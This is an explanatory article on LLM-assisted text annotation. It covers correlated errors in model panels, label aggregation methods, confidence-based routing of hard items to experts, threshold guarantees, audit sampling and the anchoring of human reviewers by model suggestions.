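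The models' majority label was right on 91% of the items where they were unanimous and on 63% of the others, so disagreement between models can help identify hard items. But a researcher who accepted every unanimous label would have accepted 29 wrong ones out of 319.

Kohli summarises the overlap with the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they fall on exactly the same items. For example, two independent models that each err on 10% of items would both err on 1% of them. If they both err on 6%, the correlation is (0.06 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56. In the nine-model panel, the average correlation φ was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

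effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

With the same average correlation, even a very large panel would provide at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The formula measures how much information repeated votes add and does not directly predict the majority vote's accuracy.

Using models from different developers or changing the prompt did little to reduce the overlap in errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. Rewording the prompt left the average correlation almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46.

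Some of the overlap may have arisen because the models interpreted "contradiction" more broadly than the human annotators did. The prompt named the three labels without defining them, and half of the mistakes on the items that every model missed were wrong uses of "contradiction". A clear codebook could correct this difference. The items were also unusually contested, but even on the 179 where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes.

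Newer models make fewer errors but still share many of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote scored 93.3%, while three equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 98%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the models averaged 71% and their vote scored 68%. This resembles the last row of the first table, where pairs of mistaken annotators outvote the one who is right.

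Shared errors can also make a statistical result look more certain than it is. If ten models compare two AI systems on 100 items, they produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples from one part of their data. The difference between the systems was significant in 79% of the samples when the test counted every vote separately, but in only 52% when it counted each item once.

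### Estimating reliability without reference labels

Simple voting gives every model equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is from the labels alone, and weights their votes accordingly. It begins with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, estimate how often they give each label to items of each provisional category.
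2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, so that reliable annotators count for more.

The process stops when the estimates no longer change. In the second step, the method multiplies the annotators' rates together. For two annotators, A and B:

P(A's label and B's label, given the true label) = P(A's label, given the true label) × P(B's label, given the true label)

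Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several annotators' labels is correct only if their errors are independent once the true label is known. Suppose half of all items are positive and three models each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. One "positive" label makes an item four times as likely to be positive as negative. If the models' errors are independent, three positive labels give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the models always err together, the second and third labels add no information and the probability is still 80%.

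The method can also misjudge which model is best. Suppose models A and B always give the same label and are right on 80% of yes-or-no items, while C is right on 90% and its errors are unrelated to theirs. C will match them on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of items. The method assumes that all errors are independent, in which case two annotators could agree on every item only if neither made mistakes. It would therefore rate A and B as 100% accurate and C, the best of the three, as 74% accurate.

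Dawid and Skene's method is better at correcting a bias that only one model has. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it when models agree poorly or when one seems to have a particular bias. It also recommends GLAD, a simpler alternative that gives each annotator a single ability score and each item a difficulty score.

The method needs at least three annotators unless it has other information. With two annotators and yes-or-no labels, the method must estimate five unknowns (the prevalence and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity), but the votes provide only three independent numbers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two LLM classifiers, but starts it from 400 human labels.

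In Kohli's tests, the method did slightly worse than a simple majority on the main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that the method's usual justification, that annotators err independently, fails for LLMs because they share training texts, synthetic data and alignment procedures. Without independence or some substitute for it, votes alone cannot show whether two models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

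One alternative is to model how the models' errors are related. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method that allows each pair of models its own tendency to vote alike, which can differ between positive and negative items. With six models, it raised accuracy over a weighted vote from 82% to 90% on whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% on toxicity, and from 61% to 68% on whether a summary is correct. The main comparison is only with other ways of voting, so it doesn't show whether the method beats the best single model. The method estimates the relationships between models from unlabelled items, and its accuracy depends on whether those relationships have the form it assumes. These results used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items, though a modest number was enough to beat the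 weighted vote.

### Letting the models discuss

Human annotators often settle disagreements by talking them through. Tseng and colleagues tried this with three different trios of models on their five datasets from finance, law and biomedicine. Each model in a trio gave a label and an explanation. If the labels matched, the item was finished. If not, each model received all three labels and explanations and labelled the item again, for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

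Agreement became nearly perfect, with fewer than ten items still in dispute after the second round. Accuracy also rose, above that of a majority vote on the models' first answers. But it stayed below the share of items that at least one model had labeled correctly at the start, which the researchers treat as the upper limit. The models had often abandoned a correct label or failed to adopt one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, rarely changed its label, whether or not it was right. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, sometimes from right to wrong. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Claude may be overconfident, or may write arguments that persuade the other models even when it is wrong, but their experiment did not test either explanation.

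The procedure also can't correct an error that all three models make at the start, because they discuss only the items they disagree on. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, because the models have seen each other's answers. Researchers who use this method should keep the initial labels and measure agreement on those.

### Panels whose members differ

Panels of models do better when the models have different weaknesses. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a vote of three models generally matched the crowd workers' consensus better than single models did, particularly when the three came from different families. Adding two more models made the match slightly worse, and one small Llama model did better than the vote on posts containing speculation.

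Amin and colleagues found that combining models from different families also improved estimates of how a group of people would rate a comment. The gain was clearest for large models, whose biases differed enough to partly cancel out. Mixtures of small or mid-sized models did no better than their strongest member. Making a single model's answers more random helped little, because its repeated answers largely share the same bias.

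Baumartz and colleagues describe a study by Weidmann and others in which pairing two models with opposing biases improved the results, though combining models was not enough by itself. Kotte's models also leaned in different directions on offensive tweets. However, averaging the estimates of two such models gives the right prevalence only if their biases are about equally large, which researchers need human labels to check.

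A vote can also fail when one model favours a particular label much more than the others do. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label passages in company accounts as "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable" for particular accounting rules. Human analysts then labelled the 8,837 items on which the models disagreed.

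| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 0.095 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% | 0.687 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% | 0.713 |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 0.671 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 64.1% | 0.671 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 82.4% | 0.817 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, giving more weight to common ones. GPT-4.1 labeled 95.5% of these items "not complied", so the majority vote was wrong whenever one other model made the same mistake. Dawid and Skene's method did no better than the majority vote, which Akasukpe and colleagues attribute to having only three annotators.

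The classifier in the last row learned from the human labels which model to trust for which kind of text. Its inputs were the models' stated probabilities for each label and a numerical representation of the text. With the probabilities alone, it reached a weighted F1 of only 0.727, so most of its advantage came from adding the text representation. This suggests that much of the advantage came from training on thousands of human labels rather than from a clever way of combining votes.

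These scores cover only items on which the models disagreed. Answering "not applicable" every time would have been 73.9% accurate on those items, and no single model did better. Nobody checked the 11,161 labels on which all three models agreed. Kohli's result shows why someone should check a random sample of such labels before relying on them.

A cascade uses models one after another instead of combining their votes. It keeps the first model's labels in the category where that model makes fewer errors, and sends the remaining items to a second model whose errors overlap little with the first's. Bombino, Boldrini and colleagues tested this in *Annotation of Positive vs Negative User Interactions for Social Sign Prediction* (2026), using GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini on 340 comments, about half of which were personal attacks. The cascade made 49 errors, compared with 54 for the best single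 model. A similar cascade for praise brought no improvement.

Even the small gain on attacks is probably overstated, because Bombino and colleagues used the reference labels to choose the models and their order. They acknowledge this and call the results inconclusive at best. A fair test would use one set of human-labelled items to choose the cascade and a different set to compare it with the best single model.

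## Giving easy items to the model and hard items to people

A cascade can also end with a person. The model keeps the items it labels confidently and sends the rest to an expert, so that experts spend their time on the items where they help most. Coverage is the share of items the model keeps.

This plan works only if the model's confidence is lower on the items it mislabels, people label the low-confidence items more accurately than the model does, and the high-confidence labels contain few enough errors to be acceptable.

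### What routing can gain

Suppose a project has 10,000 items and can afford expert labels for 2,000 of them. The model errs on 2% of the 8,000 easy items and on 30% of the 2,000 hard ones, while experts err on 5% of the items they label. The model alone would make 160 + 600 = 760 errors. How much the experts help depends on which 2,000 items they get:

| Items that go to experts | Model errors caught | Model errors left | Expert errors | Total errors |
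|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| 2,000 at random | 152 (20%) | 608 | 100 | 708 |
| 2,000 chosen by a signal that catches 60% of model errors | 456 (60%) | 304 | 100 | 404 |
| Exactly the 2,000 hard items | 600 (79%) | 160 | 100 | 260 |

The last three plans cost the same. The project pays for about 38 expert labels per error removed with random routing, but fewer than six with a signal that catches 60% of the model's errors.

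Experts who labelled all 10,000 items at the same 5% error rate would make 500 errors, more than the mixed plan's 404. But careful experts would probably do better on easy items. If they erred on only 1% of those, they would make 180 errors in total, fewer than any of the mixed plans, though at five times the cost.

### Signals of doubt

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence. The researcher adds a line to the prompt asking for a confidence score, say from 0 to 100, along with the label.

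Label probabilities are harder to get. An LLM generates text by computing a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, so the probability of the label it chose can serve as its confidence. Researchers can read these probabilities from an open model they run themselves, but many commercial services don't provide them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) accessed 19 LLMs through such services and got usable probabilities from none of them.

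Another option is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT about each item in seven ways, including a plain instruction, a multiple-choice question and a leading question that suggested an answer. On all six datasets, ChatGPT matched the human labels more often when its answers were consistent. Its stated confidence was less reliable. On a dataset of news topics, 94.3% of items scored at least 0.8, so the scores barely distinguished between items. On a dataset of paraphrases, the more confident labels were less accurate.

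Researchers can also ask several models and measure how far they disagree. The usual measure is normalised entropy, which Brown and colleagues used for disagreement among human annotators:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

Here p(x) is the share of votes for label x, and n is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 when all votes agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the labels. With five models and three labels, it takes these values:

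| Votes | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 0 |
| 4–1–0 | 0.46 |
| 3–2–0 | 0.61 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.86 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.96 |

A researcher would send the items with the highest values to people first. The measure is coarse, since five votes on three labels can produce only these five values. It is also zero when all the models make the same mistake, which the previous section showed to be common.

### How well doubt marks errors

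Researchers usually judge confidence scores by their calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on 90% of the items to which it gives 90% confidence, on 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on. To get the expected calibration error, researchers group items by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model is right on 75% of the 600 items to which it gives 90% confidence, and on 60% of the 400 items to which it gives 60%, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

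Ibrahim and Zaki measured this in September 2026 on 15 social science labelling tasks, such as politeness, emotion and political ideology. The table gives medians across the tasks for some of their models.

| Model | Calibration error | Items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
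| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2% | 63.7% |

A researcher who kept only labels with at least 90% confidence would send most items to people when using the Claude models, but very few when using GPT-5.6 Luna. More than a third of the labels kept from Luna would be wrong.

Routing needs scores that rank correct labels above wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that gave 95% confidence to every item and was right on 95% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing which items to escalate. Ibrahim and Zaki also averaged each model's accuracy over all levels of coverage, starting with its most confident labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80 on this measure and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78, although Gemini's calibration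 error was more than three times as large. The measure also rises with overall accuracy, so it doesn't isolate ranking. Still, an overconfident model can be usable if the researcher uses labelled items to set the threshold instead of taking the model's stated confidence literally.

How well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy also varies from task to task. That study mainly tested Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of text. When Jev was at least 90% confident, it was right on 97.5% of items about figurative language but on only 61.1% when predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, it was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items and right on 38% of those, about what guessing would achieve. None of the 19 LLMs beat random guessing in macro F1 on this task either. Yet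 a classifier trained on the dataset's own labels had scored 0.72 in an earlier study, so the labels do follow a pattern, probably a convention that the prompt failed to convey and that Jev's confidence therefore couldn't reflect.

It is also hard to predict where confidence scores will be unreliable. Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that Jev's scores would be least trustworthy on Indian English dialect, but its calibration there was better than that of every LLM they tested. They recommend collecting a small set of human labels for each new task before relying on a confidence threshold. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) also found that confidence could be used to identify the problem items in some runs but not in others, where the model was overconfident.

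Stated confidence may also be a better guide to a model's consistency than to its agreement with human annotators. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The confidence scores predicted fairly well whether a model would give the same label again, with calibration errors below 0.10. They predicted less well whether the label would match the majority of human annotators, with errors of 0.16 for offensive language and 0.11 for hate speech. A model that applies one interpretation of a definition consistently will report high confidence and repeat its labels, even if the annotators interpret the definition differently.

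The scores also depend on the prompt. When Reiter and colleagues put six tweets in one request, average confidence about offensive language fell by 6.6 percentage points. Asking for a score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points. A threshold therefore applies only to the prompt and batch size used to set it.

Label probabilities seem to separate right from wrong answers somewhat better than stated confidence does. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi had GPT-4-turbo judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A randomly chosen correct judgment had a higher label probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time, and a higher stated confidence 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Both measures badly overstated the model's accuracy, with calibration errors of about 0.22.

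Jung and colleagues reduced that error to about 0.10 with a method they call "simulated annotators". They prompted the model five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaged the probabilities. But examples with random labels reduced the error almost as much, to 0.11, so most of the benefit apparently came from varying the prompt, not from imitating real people.

Some labels are wrong even when the model gives them a very high probability. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) looked for a probability cut-off above which GPT-4 always matched the human majority. On most of their datasets they found none, even when they kept only the 10% of items on which GPT-4 was most confident.

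They had more success using disagreement between models to screen whole tasks. Across ten tasks, the more the models agreed with each other, the more they tended to agree with people (rank correlation 0.65). On one task, deciding whether a code change had fixed a warning, two people reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 and the three best models only 0.12. From the models' low agreement alone, a researcher would know to give the whole task to people before paying for any human labels. High agreement between models is less informative. On whether a code summary was concise, the models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with people at 0.21, and the people agreed with each other at only 0.24.

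Disagreement among models can also identify individual items to send to people. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) sorted comments from peer reviews of scientific papers by whether the reviewer was checking a claim or judging the value of the work. It compared the vote of three open models with the majority of five people on 470 comments. The vote matched the human majority on 95.8% of the comments where the models were unanimous and 56.5% of those where they split. These percentages imply that the models split on about 69 comments, which contained about 30 of the 47 mismatches. Sending those comments, 15% of the total, to people would therefore have caught nearly two thirds of the mismatches, slightly more than the 60% in the worked example.

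### Whether people do better on the doubtful items

Catching a mismatch helps only if the person who gets the item is more likely to be right. People often disagree about the items that are doubtful for models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowd workers labelled texts on which LLMs had disagreed to different degrees. The average entropy of the workers' labels rose from 0.54 on the texts where the LLMs disagreed least to 0.80 where they disagreed most. For scale, an 88% to 12% split on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.53, and a 76% to 24% split has an entropy of 0.80.

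Na and Kim found the same pattern by looking at agreement among people. The five people all agreed on 352 of the 470 comments and split on the other 118.

| | Five people unanimous | Five people split |
|---|---|---|
| Three open models (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3-Super) | 96.6% | 70.3% |
| Three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6) | 97.2% | 74.6% |

The table shows how often the models' vote matched the human majority. Replacing the models' label with one person's on the contested comments would have gained almost nothing. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.1% of all comments, which implies that the average annotator matched the majority on about 73% of the contested ones, even though that annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

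A blind comparison gave a similar result with a much harder codebook. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained coders and five LLMs applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. The models did badly by the usual standard, which is agreement with human coders. Their codes overlapped with a human coder's by 0.30 on average (where 1 is identical), compared with 0.52 between human coders. An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing their source. When the researcher preferred one set in a human–LLM pair, it was the human's 51.5% of the time, a difference from an even split that is well within chance. This is one expert's judgment, and the pairs were not limited to doubtful items, but it undermines the assumption that a person's label is better whenever it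 differs from a model's.

One more expert opinion settles little on a truly ambiguous item. If 60% of competent experts would choose one label and 40% the other, a single expert gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a panel of three gives it only 65% of the time. The project then records the expert label as definite, even though another expert would quite likely have contradicted it.

In the worked example, if experts err on 25% of the hard items instead of 5%, even perfect routing leaves 160 + 500 = 660 errors. The project would then pay for 2,000 expert labels to remove 100 errors.

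Escalating an item to an expert makes most sense when the expert has something the model lacks, such as subject knowledge or access to the rest of the file. When the problem is in the codebook, adding a rule takes less work than deciding each item individually. Items that are still disputed after that need either several human labels or a label that records the disagreement.

### Setting the threshold

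Jung and colleagues worked out how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The researcher picks the largest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α. The method then looks for a confidence threshold λ such that

P(model's label = human label | model's confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The threshold comes from the calibration set, a random sample of items that people have labelled. An unlucky sample could make the model look better than it is, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ, where the researcher also chooses δ. With α and δ both at 0.10, at least 90% of calibration sets should lead to a threshold above which the model agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

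The method starts with a very high threshold and counts the disagreements among the calibration items above it. From this count it computes an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate of disagreement that is still reasonably compatible with the data. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds α. Here is an invented example with 500 calibration items:

| Threshold | Items above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
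|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.85 | 350 | 30 | 8.6% | 10.8% |

The method sets the threshold at 0.90, which gives 60% coverage. At 0.85 the observed disagreement rate is still under 10%, but the true rate might not be. A stricter guarantee of at most 1% disagreement, with the same δ, would require at least 230 confident calibration items with no mismatches.

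The safety margin matters in practice. Jung and colleagues tested the method on predicting which of two summaries people preferred. They aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test items.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels everything | 100% | 0% |
| Keep GPT-4's labels with at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
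| Lowest threshold with an observed rate under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Threshold with the upper bound, three models in a cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade in the last row started with Mistral-7B, passed items below that model's confidence threshold to GPT-3.5, and passed items below GPT-3.5's threshold to GPT-4. The two cheaper models supplied more than half of the labels the cascade kept. Items below GPT-4's own threshold got no label, and in an annotation project would go to a person.

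Such savings still exist with current models. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's confident labels and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a threshold of 0.8, this cascade had a median accuracy of 67.4% at 56% of the cost of using Gemini alone, which had a median accuracy of 67.8%. The cascade had no human stage and no guarantee, and an accuracy of 67% would be too low for many uses.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee covers only the items that the models label. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole dataset. It sets two thresholds on a single uncertainty score. A fast model labels the items below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those in between, and people label the rest. The method chooses the thresholds that minimize cost while keeping the overall error rate under a limit. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut costs by 78.5% compared with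 using human labels throughout, with an error rate under 5%.

Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as correct, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers but not for most annotation. In the worked example with 404 errors, their method would count only the model's 304, giving an error rate of 3.0% instead of the true 4.0%.

### What the guarantee assumes

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) later tested Jung and colleagues' method in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, with less reassuring results. They used four datasets of human preferences, newer open models and a target of 85% agreement. The table shows how many of 1,000 random splits met the target with one of their two cascades.

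| Confidence score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| Simulated annotators, calibrated threshold | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Learned score, calibrated threshold | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

Using the model's unadjusted confidence never met the target on two of the datasets. The calibrated threshold did much better, but on two datasets it met the target in fewer than the promised 90% of splits. With the other cascade, it fell below 90% on all four. The last row uses a small neural network that Jin and colleagues trained on about 3,000 further examples to rank correct judgments above incorrect ones. This method did best in every case, but it still fell below 90% in some.

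Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises, which did not always hold in their data. This may not be the whole explanation, because the method checks every threshold before accepting it. An uneven relationship should therefore mostly make it stop early and keep fewer items. Whatever the cause, researchers should test a chosen threshold on human labels not used to choose it.

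The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same population as the calibration items. A threshold set on last year's posts may fail on this year's, or on posts from another platform. It may also fail if the prompt or the model version changes, because the scores then mean something different.

The guarantee applies to the average over all the labels the model keeps, so it can hold even when the labels for one group's texts contain far more errors than those for another's. That would distort comparisons like the earlier one between two groups of authors.

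### Labelling everything cheaply instead

Routing items between a model and people makes sense only if the human labels add enough to justify their cost. A researcher training a classifier could instead let a model label everything and accept the errors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties.

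An open Llama model first picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of nearly 278,000. To decide whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, annotators answered whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the comments. The researchers set aside 1,200 of these for evaluation, each labelled by several workers, and used the other 3,800, which had one label each, as training data. GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about all 25,974 comments.

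Hakimi and colleagues then trained four small language models as classifiers on different sets of labels, ten times each, and scored them against the crowd's majority labels.

| Training labels | Labelling cost | Macro F1 of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, comments chosen at random | $44 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| 530 human labels, comments chosen by uncertainty | $44 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
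| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $4 | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | $28 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four classifiers scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than their counterparts trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. The fourth scored slightly lower. Classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, did about as well as those trained on human labels.

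The second row of the table uses active learning, in which people label comments that the classifier repeatedly selects as the ones that should improve it most. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random choice. Selecting the comments whose labels the classifier was least certain about came closest, with a small lead in most comparisons. The researchers think that the Llama filter had already removed the irrelevant comments that active learning would otherwise help avoid, so active learning may help more on unfiltered data.

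This is good evidence that cheap labels can be enough to train a classifier, but weaker evidence against routing, which the study did not test. Active learning selects useful training examples, while routing sends a model's doubtful labels to people for correction. The human labels also came from crowd workers, not experts. An expert who relabelled 120 of the evaluation comments without seeing the crowd's answers agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Still, the prices make the objection to routing hard to dismiss. At the crowd workers' rate of about 8 cents a label, sending a tenth of the comments to people would have cost over $200, nearly eight times the cost of labelling all of them with GPT-5.2.

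The cheap labels had a hidden cost, though. The researchers looked at how confident the classifiers were when they were wrong:

| Source of training labels | Errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3,800 human labels | 2% to 14% |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | 11% to 30% |
| About 25,000 Qwen3.5 labels | 21% to 39% |

A platform that sent only low-confidence comments to human moderators would therefore miss more of the errors made by a classifier trained on LLM labels, even if that classifier made fewer errors overall. However, the LLM-trained classifiers also had more than six times as many examples, and more training data may raise confidence regardless of where the labels come from.

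Using cheap model labels for every comment is also riskier in a study of how common hostility is, which can't tolerate as much labeling error as a classifier can. GPT-5.2 labeled 21.8% of all the comments hostile, which is probably too many, since the adjusted human share is roughly 17%. The unadjusted share in the human evaluation labels was 21.7%, but the researchers had deliberately included more comments that seemed likely to be hostile. Qwen3.5 labeled 30.6% of all the comments hostile, and GPT-5.2 labeled 30.2% hostile when a single question replaced the two.

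### Auditing the confident labels

When the model is confident but wrong, the error never reaches review, however good the experts are. In the worked example with a signal that catches 60% of model errors, 304 errors remain among the 8,000 labels that nobody reads. This may be tolerable if the errors are scattered at random, but often they won't be. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than the crowd workers did, by 49 and 55 percentage points. Comparing the two models would not have revealed the problem, because their labels were skewed in the same direction.

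Expert labels on the escalated items can't show how many of the confident labels are wrong either. They measure the model's accuracy only on items where its confidence was low, which is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. If the experts find that the model was wrong on 23% of the escalated items, as they would in this example, the confident labels could still contain almost any number of errors.

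The remedy is an audit sample, in which experts label a random selection of the items the model labeled with high confidence. Preferably, the experts don't see the model's answers, which could sway them. The sample has to cover the whole range of confidence above the threshold, not just the items near it. Researchers should record each item's chance of selection so that they can use the sample to correct their estimates. They also need a new sample whenever the source of the texts, the prompt or the model changes.

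An audit of 300 of the 8,000 confident labels would find about 11 errors if the signal works as well as in the 60% case, and about 23 if it is no better than random routing. With 11 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 6.5%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a signal that has failed completely, but too small to compare subgroups. The 300 audit labels would have to come out of the budget for doubtful items, so a few more of the model's errors would stay in the data. Without the audit, the researchers could not tell whether their dataset contains about 400 errors or about 700.

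## How experts should contribute: checking labels, labelling blind or writing rules

Once project leaders have picked out the hard items, they can show an expert the model's label and ask for corrections, or hide the label and ask for a fresh one. They can also ask the expert for a rule for deciding such cases and add it to the codebook, so that the model applies it to the whole archive.

### Checking suggested labels

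Checking suggested labels can save time, because accepting a good one takes one click. But a suggestion may also sway the checker's judgment, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses in advance.

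In the main part, workers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination and chose from 20 themes. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list marked as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions from GPT-4 |
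|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions did not save time. Workers who saw them took longer, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, but one extra question is unlikely to have cancelled out a large saving. These workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, yet they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as everyone else. They followed the suggestions closely in all three formats, including the one that disclosed the use of AI.

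The suggestions also changed what the labels showed about the conversations. Only 4 excerpts were labelled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data when workers had no suggestions, compared with 19 when they had the plain list. Some of the additional labels may be right, since a worker choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one. The study had no expert labels to show which were correct and which were mistakes that the workers accepted.

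Experts may resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but the little evidence there is suggests that they are anchored too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and on another without. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. Average speed more than doubled, from 96 to 225 words a minute, but it varied a great deal. One expert went from 110 to 130 words a minute and another from 87 to 330. (The average leaves out the fourth, whose work was interrupted.)

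An earlier stage of the same study shows how a model's suggestions can lead experts to overlook what it left out. Two experts drew up a list of topics from scratch and ended with 27. Two others started from GPT-4's list of 22 and cut it to 12, mostly merging or removing topics rather than adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics, including policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in GPT-4's list.

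### Why scoring a model on checked labels is circular

Anchoring does the most damage when researchers use the checked labels to measure the model's accuracy. Suppose a model labels 70% of items correctly, and reviewers never change a correct label. The result then depends on how many of its errors they correct:

| Errors that reviewers correct | True accuracy of the checked labels | Model's accuracy when scored on them |
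|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70% |
| Half | 85% | 85% |
| A fifth | 76% | 94% |
| None | 70% | 100% |

If a model is scored against its own labels after experts have reviewed them, every error the experts miss stays in the labels and counts as a correct answer. The score therefore measures how often the experts kept the model's label, which is a poor measure of how often the label was right.

Schroeder and colleagues observed this inflation directly. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen no suggestions, but the same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.79 when scored against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. For the theme of health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. An open Llama model's F1 rose about as much when workers reviewed its suggestions.

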